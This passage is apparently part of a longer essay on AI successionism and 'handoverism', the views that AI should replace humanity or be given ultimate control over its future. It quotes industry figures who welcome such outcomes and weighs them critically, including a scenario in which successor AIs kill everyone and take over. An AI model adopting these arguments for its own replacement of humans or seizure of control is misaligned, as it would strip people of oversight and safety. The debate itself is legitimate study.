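Successionism has been gaining ground among technologists for about a decade, according to Samuel. In September 2025, Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, held an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences on creating a "worthy successor", an AI so impressive that we would want it to replace us. Samuel, who attended for Vox, reports that staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI were there, along with people from think tanks that influence American AI policy. When Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said that AI should just be a tool for human flourishing, Faggella told him he was probably in the only room in the country where most people disagreed.

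Faggella compares consciousness, and the moral value that comes with it, to a flame, and humanity to the torch that currently carries it. He thinks the flame may be the rarest thing in the universe, and suggests that if AI could carry it much further, and have kinds of bliss that we can't imagine, we should let it. He contrasts people who tie their morals to human chromosomes with those willing to ask "the cosmic questions".

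The torch image expresses the vessel view better than pouring liquid between cups does, because a flame really can pass from one torch to another. But Amy's experiences still wouldn't pass to a successor, and lighting a second torch doesn't put out the first. If all that matters is how far the flame spreads, we have a reason to make conscious machines, but the case for human extinction also needs Shiller's premise that resources are scarce, so that the two torches compete for fuel. Ball uses the flame differently, because he cares about who has tended it.

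Not everyone at the symposium agreed with Faggella. Some were transhumanists, who want to use technology to improve human beings and keep some version of humanity going. A biologist hoped that AI would work out how to merge with us, and expected only a select group to make the transition. A researcher at a large AI company told Samuel that he didn't mind if no humans survived, because AIs had learned from human writing and so the human spirit would live on in them. That is a very thin kind of survival, because a machine could be trained partly on Amy's letters and never think of her again.

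Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award in 2025, puts more weight on parenthood. Landymore reports in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* that the writer David A. Price calls people with such views "cheerful apocalyptics". Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* includes passages from Price's essay in which Sutton compared AIs to children and asked whether you would want a button that turned your child off if it did the wrong thing. When Price then asked whether Sutton would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity, Sutton answered that he didn't think there was anything sacred about human DNA.

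Few opponents of replacing humans with successor minds rest their case on DNA, and Panickssery and Williams don't. Comparing successor minds to children also doesn't show that humans should give way to them. Parents don't fit their children with off switches, but they spend years teaching them not to hurt people, and if a grown son tries to kill his parents, nobody thinks they should let him because he is younger and stronger.

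Supporters of *effective accelerationism*, or e/acc, a movement that began in 2022, want AI to advance as fast as possible. Its founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, describes it as a "meta-religion" with faith in the universe's drive towards increasingly intelligent systems, and has written that it has no particular allegiance to biology. Even if the universe does have such a drive, we couldn't infer from it what we should want.

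Treating one measurable quantity as the point of everything is also risky. Someone might choose complexity, for example, because brains and societies are so complex. A standard measure, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest computer program that would produce a given string of data. By that measure, a page of random letters is more complex than a page of *Hamlet*, because random letters contain no patterns that could make the program shorter. A universe that maximised Kolmogorov complexity would be full of noise. Successionists who value intelligence are a little less exposed to this problem, but perhaps only because nobody has measured intelligence so precisely.

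*The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, a hostile account in The Nation, quotes a 2017 blog post in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that we will be the first species to design our own descendants. He thought we would either serve as the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and fade away, or find a way to merge with it, which would be something between replacement and survival. In May 2026 he wrote that OpenAI wants to build tools to elevate people, "not entities to replace them". The two remarks are compatible if people become the descendants, though many wouldn't regard that as being elevated by a tool.

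Critics have also tried to explain why successionism appeals to people who build AI. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit points out that most of them know the argument that minds much more powerful than ours might not leave us in control. They are building such minds anyway, yet like nearly everyone, they want to be the heroes of their own stories. Believing that the machines are our rightful heirs would be a relief, because the work would then be noble even if it ended badly for humans.

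Kulveit's account may well be true of some engineers, but a comforting belief can still be true. Some people who have never worked on AI find succession attractive, and the rest of us have an obvious motive for concluding that humans ought to continue. The account is a better reason for engineers to recheck their arguments than for others to dismiss them.

### Handing over control

Late in 2026 the argument shifted from who should come after us to who should be in charge. *Handoverism* is the belief that humanity should give an AI ultimate control over its future. It differs from successionism because handover and succession can each happen without the other. People could live comfortably under an AI government for thousands of years, or they could stay in charge until the last of them died but choose to have no human children. But if an AI made all the important decisions, humans would have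 a say over their successors only for as long as it let them.

In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes talking to someone who was building AI at a large company and expected a benevolent AI to rule us permanently. The builder didn't want this, but he thought nobody could stop superintelligence, and his greatest fear was that everyone would die. Ball calls this attitude the silent consensus. He says some people who share it think the end of human control would be good, while others hate the idea but can't imagine a realistic alternative.

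On 25 November, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that many people at Anthropic thought humanity should give up some decision-making to superintelligent systems. The same day, Amodei denied believing anything of the kind (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He distinguished letting AI govern people from letting it do particular jobs, such as driving a car or designing a drug.

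Connor Williams (2026) does not accept the denial. *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* argues that support for a handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's essays and from more open statements by the company's other leaders. Mowshowitz thinks the denial matches Amodei's earlier public statements, but he doubts that anyone at the AI companies has a workable alternative to a handover. Not building superintelligence is the only plan he knows of that avoids a handover and isn't at least as bad as one.

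Much of this dispute is about what is possible. Ball and the man Teslo met would both prefer humans to stay in control, but they disagree about whether to resign themselves to losing it.

### How many people agree

Few figures on opinion exist, and the ones in circulation don't come from polls. Connor Williams repeats an estimate by Teslo that 30–40% of people working on AI safety support a handover, with a higher share inside the AI companies. The estimate is one writer's impression, not based on a sample, and it concerns control, so it doesn't show how many of these people would be content to see humanity end. Samuel thinks the average person would find the symposium's answers repugnant, which is very likely. But the symposium's guests were invited, so their answers don't show how far opinion among researchers has moved.

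A proper survey would need careful wording. Asked "Would it be acceptable for AI to replace humanity?", one person may picture robots killing their family, another having no grandchildren, and a third uploading themselves. All three could answer no for different reasons, and any of them might answer yes to a different description. It would be more informative to describe Case 1 and Case 2 separately and to state whether the successors are conscious and whether the people alive agreed. Asking about equally happy successors, and then about much happier ones, would show whether a preference for humans was only a tie-breaker.

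### Disagreements about value and about fact

Some people who argue about succession would change sides if they learned new facts. Faggella wants consciousness to continue, so proof that machines feel nothing would remove his reason to welcome them. Panickssery objects to succession and would still prefer humans even if the machines felt everything we do. Alexander is between them, since consciousness is only one of his conditions for accepting successors.

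To see where values alone divide people, suppose that everyone agrees on the facts in each of four futures:

| Future | Someone who cares only about the amount of happiness | Someone who prefers a human future |
|---|---|---|
| Unconscious machines replace humans | Bad | Bad |
| Happy successors kill everyone and take over | Good if the gain is large enough | Bad |
| Everyone freely agrees to have happy successors instead of children | Good | Within people's rights, but a loss |
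| Happy successors and humans live side by side | Good, though more successors might be better | Good, if humans keep enough resources and control |

The two sides can agree on a good deal in the first and last rows. Neither wants an empty or joyless world, and both can accept a mixture. If half the newcomers in Case 2 were human, the total would be 42,000 units, which keeps half of the successors' advantage over no replacement. In a large enough universe, both kinds of mind might have all they could use.

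Sharing works well when each side mainly cares about its own life, but less well when one side objects to what the other does, wherever it happens. Someone who can't bear the thought of factory farms won't be comforted to hear that everyone on another planet is vegetarian. Similarly, a committed successionist might come to think it cruel to create a human child, who will age, fall ill and lose people she loves, when her parents could have had an artificial child who would suffer none of this. He would then want to stop human births even on a planet he never intended to visit. The parents could answer that their daughter is glad to be alive, and that the artificial child would not have been her.
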